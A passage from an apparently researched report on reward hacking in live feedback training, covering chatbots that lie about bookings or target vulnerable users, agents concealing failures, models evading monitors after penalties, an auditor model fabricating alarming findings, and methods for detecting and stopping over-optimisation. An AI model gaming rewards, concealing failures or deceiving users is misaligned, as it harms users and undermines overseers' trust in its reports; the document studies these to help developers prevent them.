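The usual remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the original training. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the starting model.

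These experiments show that a common training method can produce models that find and target users who reward harm. They do not show how many real users would reward it, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The researchers acknowledge that the conversations about harmful decisions were unrealistic, since users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They also cite a concurrent study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators on factual and coding questions, which suggests that the incentive to exploit feedback does not depend on simulated users.

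### Goodbyes that earn hearts

In Meta's work with real users, Han and colleagues chose Love reactions as a signal partly because they correlated with continued use. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages that received a Love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model on past reactions and used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 in every version.

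| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The changes in Love reactions come from live A/B tests, while the helpfulness scores come from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. The 28% gain is far too large to be due to chance (95% confidence interval about 19% to 37%).

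Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the reward model learned this association. The aggressive version then said goodbye when nobody was leaving. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again each time the user wrote back. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

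The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2 percentage points more replies, so even if each doubled the chance of a heart, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues identify as the main change. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Whether a more cheerful tone is an improvement depends on what the developer wants from the chatbot, so it can't be determined from the hearts.

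Han and colleagues controlled the problem by trying several weights and keeping the Love reward small. For future work, they propose rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply is already very helpful. This would prevent a large gain in hearts from offsetting a loss of helpfulness, as it can under a weighted sum. Their reward model learned from past reactions and received no new ones during training, so their system is not a live loop either.

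### Recommendations without a reward model

A reward model can also fail when it scores options that few users have tried. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) studied this in film and book recommenders in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*. They compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model, with a method that uses only recorded ratings.

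The simpler method, exponential reward-weighted fine-tuning, trains the system to imitate users' past choices but gives each choice a weight of

e^(r/λ)

where r is the user's rating and λ controls how strongly ratings matter. With λ = 1, a five-star choice counts about 55 times as much as a one-star choice. With λ = 0.5, it counts nearly 3,000 times as much. A smaller λ concentrates on the best ratings but also gives lucky or careless ratings more influence. On the three public datasets, performance peaked at a λ of about 0.5 to 1 and fell on either side.

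Chidambaram and colleagues tested the systems on items that users later rated 4.5 or higher. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the system placed the item among its top ten recommendations. The predicted rating is the reward model's average score for the system's recommendations. The table shows results for two sets of film ratings, one from 6,040 users and one from 138,493.

| Method | Predicted rating, smaller set | Hit rate, smaller set | Predicted rating, larger set | Hit rate, larger set |
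|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without ratings | 3.87 | 24.1% | 3.74 | 30.4% |
| PPO against the reward model | 4.48 | 6.7% | 3.75 | 21.4% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model | 3.37 | 1.6% | 4.40 | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuning weighted by rating | 3.66 | 26.1% | 3.79 | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning with exponential weights | 3.69 | 27.1% | 3.86 | 32.4% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the collapse of PPO and DPO to reward hacking. The results for PPO on the smaller set and DPO on the larger one fit that explanation, because predicted ratings were high but the recommendations were poor. But DPO on the smaller set lowered the predicted rating too, so exploiting the reward model cannot be the whole reason it failed.

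The reward model was poor to begin with. On the smaller set, its squared error was 1.22, compared with 0.92 for predicting each film's average rating. The test may also exaggerate the damage, because a recommendation earns no credit if the user never watched the film, even if they would have loved it. Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO and DPO to do better where reward models generalise well.

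One paper calls its method immune to reward hacking because it doesn't use a reward model. That removes one source of error, but the method still learns from ratings. If users give five stars to something that harms them, the method will recommend more of it.

Exponential weights would also have changed Composer's first incident. Because they are always positive, even a failed attempt makes valid attempts slightly more likely and never shifts probability towards discarded actions. Chidambaram and colleagues make the same point about recommendations, where negative weights shift probability to items users have not seen. But the model learns less from failure, because training can only make it imitate a bad action less strongly and cannot directly lower that action's probability.

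### Whether live users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward logic can contain an error. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score with no outside check, whereas live users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving. Developers can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training system.

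There is a good case that live user feedback is harder to exploit than fixed tests or simulations. Users run the code on their own data, so a program that passes only a known set of tests will soon annoy them. Users also differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. Live training also removes tricks that work only in simulations, which models sometimes try when they recognise a fake environment, as Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital.

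The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can check a simulated score, for example with a stronger judge or a person who reads the transcripts. Composer's own incidents also only partly support the argument. Users could see when a broken tool call had done nothing or when the model had asked a question instead of making an edit, but the reward did not penalise either, however unforgiving the users were. Cursor's staff still had to find the faults and rewrite the reward.

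Jackson and colleagues' argument also holds only on their own condition that the reward truly captures what users want. When users cannot see a fault, the reward may fail that condition even if every reaction is sincere. Let s be the probability that an honest attempt at a task succeeds, and let d be the probability that the user discovers a concealed failure before the system computes the reward. If users keep all work that seems sound and reject the rest, concealment earns more than honest work when

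1 − d > s

An agent may be able to fix a bug 60% of the time, but it could also write code that hides the error message. If users notice this within the hour in 30% of cases, they keep 70% of the concealed failures and only 60% of the honest attempts, so training favours concealment. For training to favour honest attempts, users would have to notice over 40% of the concealed failures. They would have to notice more on harder tasks, such as over 90% for a bug that the agent can fix only 10% of the time.

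The same inequality applies to automatic tests, with d as the chance that the tests catch the failure. Users are better at catching a program that works only on the test inputs, because they run it on other inputs. But a security scan may detect an insecurely stored password every time, while a user sees only a login page that works. So whether users or automatic tests are more likely to catch a fault depends on the type of fault.

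Live users also reveal information about themselves that a benchmark doesn't provide. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In a conversation with a user, it can pick up what that person is likely to approve of. A variety of users protects against tricks that the model tries on everyone, but not against tricks that it uses only on the people who fall for them.

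Users may also see exactly what the model is doing and approve of it, even though it harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples included Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and writing all of a user's romantic messages. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

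This is an association, and the study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer to the AI. But some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them, and a rating given during the conversation could not reflect that regret.

A preference for an agreeable model can also last. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). This GPT-4o was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025, and only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Even so, the protesters' attachment shows that waiting longer for feedback will not always reverse a favourable rating.

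Users are better protected in coding than in conversation, because they are unlikely to approve of a program that crashes. They are less protected against faults that appear after the hour or so in which Composer usually receives its feedback. If agents start working for hours at a time, as Cursor expects, users will also see fewer of the steps behind the result, like the customers who could not see that their booking had failed.

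## Detecting over-optimisation and deciding when to stop

The measured reward cannot reveal faults that it fails to penalise, so a developer also needs a measure of the intended goal that training does not use. For each new checkpoint, the developer can compare both measures with those of an older checkpoint that serves other users at the same time. The results suggest which kind of over-optimisation, if either, has occurred:

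| Measured reward on fresh data | Independent measure of the goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is working |
| Falls | Falls | Training has overshot the best value of the measured reward |
| Rises | Falls | The proxy reward and the intended goal have come apart |
| Falls | Rises | The reward penalises something that helps users |

The clarifying-question agent showed the first failure when training reused an old gradient, and the second when its reward peaked at a question rate that was too high.

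The measured reward must come from fresh interactions, because the reward on a reused batch can rise by chance alone, as in the Tab example.

Both failures can occur together. Suppose the measured reward peaks at 50%, users are best served at 20%, and training on old data has moved the agent to 60%. Training on fresh data will bring it back to 50% and restore the measured reward, but users will still be worse off than they were at 10%, where training started.

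### Checks outside the reward

The most direct check is to have experts or a stronger model grade a sample of sessions. They can run the code and read the whole transcript, which a busy user may not do. The check misses any error that the graders share with the reward. It also becomes less independent if the developer uses it to choose among many checkpoints, because this partly favours checkpoints whose faults the graders overlooked.

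The best stopping point can differ even between two tests of the same skill. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to handle requests that need a tool it does not yet have. Its score on a validation set about buying homes rose from 60.2% to a peak of 71.8% at step 35. On a public benchmark of the same skill, it peaked at 54.5% at step 15. Each benchmark score comes from one evaluation, so the exact step of that peak is uncertain.

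An overall score can also stay steady while accuracy falls in some categories. In another of their runs, the benchmark's overall score stayed between 59% and 60% from step 25 to step 45. But from step 30 to step 45, accuracy fell in two categories that training didn't target, from 72% to 68% on ordinary multi-turn tasks and from 61% to 53% on tasks with long inputs.

Later outcomes, such as bug reports and reverted changes, can expose faults that users could not see when they accepted the code. These outcomes arrive too late to help the developer decide whether to release a checkpoint. With a five-hour cycle, a bug report after two weeks concerns a checkpoint about 67 versions old. The developer can still use the report to test the reward. If highly rewarded edits cause as many bugs as other edits, the reward is a poor guide to quality. This test requires a record of which checkpoint produced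 each edit.

The developer can measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point without anyone judging its responses, by calculating the KL divergence from the two models' probabilities. If the divergence over a whole response is K, the rate of any behaviour in those responses can have changed by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore rules out a change of more than 10 percentage points. A large divergence is harder to interpret, because useful learning and over-optimisation both move the policy.

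A small average divergence per token can allow a large change over a long response. At 0.00001 per token, a 10,000-token response has a divergence of 0.1, which allows a change of up to 22 points. Chen and colleagues add that training one step of a task can alter the model's behaviour at other steps, because all steps share the same weights. A divergence averaged over the training responses does not measure this effect, so they recommend choosing checkpoints by performance on complete tasks.

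If the loop uses a reward model, the developer can train several on different samples of users' reactions and compare their scores. The scores tend to be similar for familiar responses and to differ for unusual ones, so growing disagreement suggests that the policy is producing responses unlike those in the data. But the models may share errors, such as overrating flattery because the users did. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation between the models' scores is only about 0.32. A loop like Tab's can't use this check because it turns reactions directly into rewards, without a reward model.

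Reading transcripts can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the behaviour that bothered some of GPT-4o's testers. Someone who reads 200 random sessions has an 87% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of all sessions, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in 0.1%.

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used a small model to summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts from a model they were training. They then grouped similar summaries into 14 types of strategy and tracked how common each was during training. This can reveal a strategy that nobody named in advance, if the summaries mention it.

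Behaviour can also look right for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Counting the coins it collected would have revealed the problem only after the coin was moved. Similarly, a coding agent might ask questions to understand the user or to avoid a risky edit. To find out which, a developer could test it on requests that are clear but difficult to carry out. An agent that asks only to resolve ambiguity should not ask questions about these requests.

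### Behaviour counts and audits

Suppose an agent edits code in 60% of sessions. Measured on n independent sessions, that rate has a standard error of

√( 0.6 × 0.4 / n )

With 10,000 sessions, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. If reviewers audit 200 sessions and judge 60% of them successful, the standard error of that figure is 3.5 points. At ten minutes a session, the audit would take 33 hours, whereas software can count edits automatically.

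Suppose both true rates then fall by half a point with every update. There is an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a known starting rate once the fall reaches 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.4 points for the count and 9.7 for the audit. The fall reaches the count's threshold after three updates, or 15 hours at Composer's pace, and the audit's after 20 updates, or about four days.

But the count does not show whether the change is bad. An agent that edits less may be asking sensible questions about vague requests, as Cursor wants, or avoiding edits that might lose reward, as Composer did. A developer can use the count to decide when to investigate, then choose what to do based on the audit.

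The audit can be much more precise if reviewers read only requests that the old and new checkpoints handle differently. The developer runs both checkpoints on the same 10,000 logged requests and picks out those where one edits and the other asks a question. Suppose these make up 5% of the total. Reviewers read 200 of the pairs and score each +1 if the new response is better and −1 if the old one is. The average score has a standard error of at most 0.071. For the effect on all requests, the standard error is 5% of that, or at most 0.35 percentage points, which is a tenth of the standard error from the random audit.

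This comparison works for the first response but not for a whole session, because nobody knows how the user would have replied to the other version. Some pairs will also differ by chance, since both policies sample their responses. Those pairs take up reviewers' time but do not favour either version.

Tracking more behaviours produces more false alarms. Someone who checks 20 counts after every five-hour cycle makes 96 comparisons a day. At the usual 5% level, they will get about five false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. A threshold of three standard errors reduces this to about one every four days, and four standard errors to about one every five months. Four standard errors is only 2 points for the count of edits, so the stricter threshold can still detect small changes there, but it is 14 points for the random audit.

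### Why a behaviour spreads during training

A change in behaviour can also be estimated before users see the new checkpoint. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for the effect of an update on any trait that can be scored from the request and response. Let s be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the response's importance weight (its new probability divided by its old one). The change in the trait's rate is

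change = Cov(w, s) = E[ws] − E[s]

with the averages taken over the old policy's responses. The second form follows because w averages 1. Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

Suppose the old agent edits in 60% of sessions and an update makes every response that contains an edit 3% less likely. Those responses have a weight of 0.97, so E[ws] is 0.582 and the editing rate falls by 1.8 points. The formula doesn't include the reward, so a trait that earns nothing still becomes more common if it tends to appear in the responses that training makes more likely.

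Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint from the user, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 new questions with two different wrong hints and checked how often its answer changed to match the hint. The change the formula predicted closely followed the change they measured from separate responses. When hints in training had been correct at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint.

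Following hints was probably a good strategy for such a small model, because a hint that is right half the time is more reliable than a random guess among four options. The reward contained no error, yet the model learned a habit that would harm users whose suggestions were less reliable. Soubki and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring traits that the reward does not target.

The formula is useful as a warning because the developer can apply it to existing logs before deploying the new checkpoint. It also gives a precise estimate when the update is small, because it uses the same responses for both policies. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are roughly independent of the trait. With 10,000 logged responses, the standard error of the estimated change is about 0.05 points, compared with 0.7 points for a comparison of two separate samples of 10,000. If the editing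 rate fell by 0.2 points per update, the developer could detect the change from the logs after one update, but couldn't distinguish it from noise in a live comparison.

That precision disappears for long rollouts, where a few responses can carry almost all the weight. For Composer, the calculation would work better on the agent's first decision in a session than on everything it writes. The calculation also needs examples of the trait in the old logs, and it cannot predict how users will react to a behaviour they have rarely seen.

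Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find which ones make misaligned traits spread and remove them.

Most explanations of this kind have been qualitative. Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, for example, predicts that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and that the pattern's initial likelihood also matters. On this account, a Composer that avoids risky edits keeps more of its reward, so training strengthens whatever made it avoid them. With numbers, researchers could compare that explanation with others, such as a general drift towards shorter answers.

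Developers could use Trait Selection Decomposition as a warning by measuring the pressures on a trait during training and checking whether they keep pushing it in a harmful direction. This only works for traits that someone has thought of and found a way to score, and the developer must still decide whether more of the trait is harmful. Developers also still need to read transcripts to find unexpected behaviours.

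### Stopping after repeated declines

An automatic stopping rule has to distinguish a real decline from a low score caused by noise. *EvalStop*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), is a rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. It evaluates each model at regular intervals, stops training when the model's score falls k times in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. The default for RLHF is k = 2.

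Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop on simulated training curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked 55–75% of the way through training and then fell. In the others, it kept improving apart from noise. EvalStop detected 99.3% of the runs that declined, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. A rule that stopped training when the training loss levelled off detected only 38.3%, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run.

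EvalStop's 1.5% false-positive rate seems to cover all healthy jobs, including non-RLHF jobs, which it almost never stopped. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, and its false-positive rate was 64.5%, not 100%. If healthy RLHF runs make up 64.5% of all healthy jobs, EvalStop wrongly stopped about 2.3% of those runs.

More noise in the evaluations made the rule less reliable:

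| Standard deviation of evaluation noise | Declining runs caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

A larger k reduces false alarms but takes longer to respond. In the simulation, the rule stopped 93 of 200 jobs at k = 2, 57 at k = 3 and only 2 at k = 4. RLHF runs were evaluated after every 15% of training, so few had four evaluations left after their peak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the rule on real training records.

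A live loop differs from these simulations because it has no planned end, and a good model may stay on a plateau for weeks. If the true quality is constant and the noise is independent, every order of k + 1 scores is equally likely. The chance that they form k declines in a row is therefore 1 in (k + 1)!, the number of possible orders. This gives the following average times to a false alarm, assuming one evaluation every five hours:

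| Declines in a row | Chance for any given set of scores | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 8 evaluations (under 2 days) |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 30 evaluations (about 6 days) |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 144 evaluations (about 30 days) |

Better measurements do not lengthen these waits, because the rule uses only the order of the scores, not the size of each fall. The rule can also miss a lasting drop. If one update lowers quality and later updates leave it there, the scores fall once and then fluctuate around the new level, so the rule is hardly more likely to stop training than before.

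A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to this case. Let m be the expected score, x the latest score and s its standard error. After each evaluation, the developer updates a running total C:

C ← max( 0, C + (m − x)/s − 0.5 )

and raises an alarm when C exceeds 4. Scores well below expectation increase the total, and higher ones reduce it. By a standard approximation, a constant model causes a false alarm about once in 340 evaluations, or every 70 days. If quality falls by one standard error and stays there, the alarm comes after about eight evaluations, or less than two days.

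Zhang and colleagues considered such methods but preferred to count declines because operators can easily understand k. A CUSUM also needs a reliable value for m, which a live product can get from a fixed older checkpoint serving the same day's users.

### Stopping on the measured reward

If a measure of the goal is too expensive to collect often, the developer may have to stop on the measured reward. Chen and colleagues illustrate the cost with a toy model. Let θ be the amount of training, and let

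measured reward = 1 − e^(−θ)

true reward = 1 − e^(−θ) − 0.15θ

The measured reward always rises, but more and more slowly. The term 0.15θ represents harm that the measured reward leaves out. The true reward peaks when an extra unit of training adds as much harm as benefit, at e^(−θ) = 0.15, or θ ≈ 1.9. Training reaches this point at about step 10, where the true reward is 0.565. By step 60, it falls to 0.449.

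Chen and colleagues ran 400 simulations with an evaluation noise of 0.02 and a patience of four, which normally means that training stops after four evaluations without a new best score:

| Measure used for stopping | Average stopping step | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9.2 | 0.560 |
| Measured reward | 19.0 | 0.547 |

Relying on the measured reward delayed the stop by about ten steps but lowered the true reward by only 0.013. The measured reward never declined, but it triggered a stop once its improvements became smaller than the noise. This worked well because the measured reward levelled off soon after the true reward peaked. If it had risen steadily, as the proxy score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, waiting for it to level off could have allowed much more harm.

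The best stopping point also depends on the harm per unit of training, which the developer does not know. When Chen and colleagues raised this value from 0.08 to 0.45, the peak moved from step 22 to step 2. The measured reward was identical in every case, so a developer could not have detected the difference from its curve.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for when to stop training that works without measuring the true reward during training. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true reward.

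Describe a policy by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Its total reward is then the sum of each entry in η times the reward for that state and action. Treat the proxy reward as a vector R, and let d be the change in η from one policy to the next. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, after removing the parts of each reward that no policy can affect. The true reward cannot fall as long as

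(R · d) / ( |R| |d| ) ≥ sin θ

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the policy's change. The condition keeps that angle at or below 90° − θ. The true reward is at most θ from the proxy, so it is at most 90° from the change, and the change therefore cannot reduce the true reward.

Suppose a proxy reward has two components, R = (0.8, 0.6). Early in training, the policy can move directly along R, so the cosine of the angle between its direction of movement and R is 1. Later, the first component reaches its maximum, perhaps because the policy already takes the action it rewards every time. The policy can then improve only in the direction (0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.6. If the true reward is within 30° of the proxy, training can continue because 0.6 is above sin 30°, which is 0.5. If the true reward might be 45° away, training should stop because 0.6 is below sin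 45°, which is about 0.71. For example, a true reward of (0.99, −0.14) is 45° from the proxy and would fall if training continued.

Training can therefore become harmful when the policy can no longer improve in ways that increase both the proxy reward and the true reward. The rule stops training as soon as some possible true reward would fall, so it may stop while the actual true reward is still rising.

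Its guarantee applies to a finite set of states and actions, with fixed rewards and a known limit on the angle. A coding agent has an enormous number of possible states, and its users change over time. The developer would also have to know how wrong the proxy could be, because the guarantee no longer holds if the assumed angle is too small.

### Rolling back

The quickest response to an alarm is to restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The alarm comes some time after the damage begins, so the previous checkpoint may already be damaged. In the earlier example, the count of edits took three updates to detect a decline and the audit took 20. The developer therefore has to keep checkpoints for at least as long as the slowest check takes.

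Restoring an old checkpoint also removes any improvements made since. Interactions collected from the withdrawn versions are off-policy for the restored one, so training should resume on new data.

Rollback is enough if the problem came from old data, a small batch or an overly large step, as long as the developer corrects the cause before training resumes. If the reward itself is wrong, rollback only delays the problem. Suppose the developer restores the clarifying-question agent to a question rate of 18%, close to the best value for users, but leaves the reward's peak at 50%. After three updates, the agent will again be asking questions in 34% of turns.

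### Limiting or repairing the reward

When a reward has several components, the developer can stop one from dominating. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sets a threshold for each component, beyond which a higher score no longer indicates a better response. Training then adjusts the components' weights to keep each score within its useful range.

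In outline, if a component has average score m and threshold c, its weight changes after each batch by

w ← w − α(m − c)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose a reward for praise has a threshold of 0.60 and a weight of 0.30, and its average score has risen to 0.70. With α = 0.5, the weight falls to 0.25. If the score stays too high, the weight keeps falling and can become negative, which pushes the model back towards the threshold. A fixed weighted sum has no such limit.

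Moskovitz and colleagues found that the method improved performance on their evaluation measure. They also found that the right thresholds depend on how strongly the components are correlated, so testing each component alone can give the wrong values. They propose searching for the thresholds during a single training run, but this still requires a measure of the goal. A threshold cannot help if the component rewards the wrong behaviour from the start.

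If the developer can identify the unwanted behaviour, the obvious fix is to penalise it. That worked for Composer's broken tool calls, which software can recognise every time. Penalties are riskier when detection depends on a fallible monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that the penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

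Suppose a cheat earns a reward of 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. A crude cheat that is caught 80% of the time earns −0.6 on average, while a subtle one that is caught 10% of the time earns 0.8. If honest attempts earn 0.5, training replaces the crude cheat with the subtle one. If the model used the crude cheat in 10% of sessions before training and uses the subtle one in 40% afterwards, the monitor's alarms fall from 8% of sessions to 4%, even though cheating has quadrupled. A developer who penalises what one monitor finds therefore needs a different check to tell whether the penalty reduced cheating.

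Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that confines what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights and removes them after training, rather than penalising the cheating. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, removing these weights could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitors missed, while the models still learned the intended task.

Using GRAFT in a live loop would raise a further problem, because training has no fixed end. If the developer served the model with the extra weights, users would interact with the version that cheats. If the developer removed those weights before each deployment, the feedback would be slightly off-policy, because it would come from a different policy than the one being trained.

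Sometimes the whole reward needs replacing. Rosu and Wang trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden problems. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then planted a hidden behaviour in each target model and gave the investigator a yes-or-no reward, but it learned to state conclusions it had not established.

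Their third reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target. For half of the training, they also used targets without planted behaviour, so the model had to learn when there was nothing to find. After training, the small model scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 68.0 for quality. The realism of the small model's investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although the reward did not target realism separately. That improvement is some evidence that the model was not merely exploiting the new reward.

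Rosu and Wang could repeat an investigation as often as they needed. A live product would have to show users two responses, which takes more of their time, or ask a judge to compare them. Either option could still favour flattery. But the cases with nothing to find have a close equivalent in live coding, where the best response is sometimes to make no edit. A developer could include such requests in the checks before each release and see whether the repaired reward still pushes the agent to act.

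If the loop uses a reward model, the developer can also collect fresh labels and retrain it. The most useful responses to label are those that recent updates have made much more common. Suppose a new trick has spread from 0.5% of responses to 4%. A random sample of 200 recent responses would contain about eight examples. If responses that use the trick have become eight times as likely and most others have barely changed, sampling recent responses in proportion to their increase in likelihood would raise the trick's share of the sample to about 25%, or 50 examples in 200. The labels must come from people or tests that can recognise the trick.
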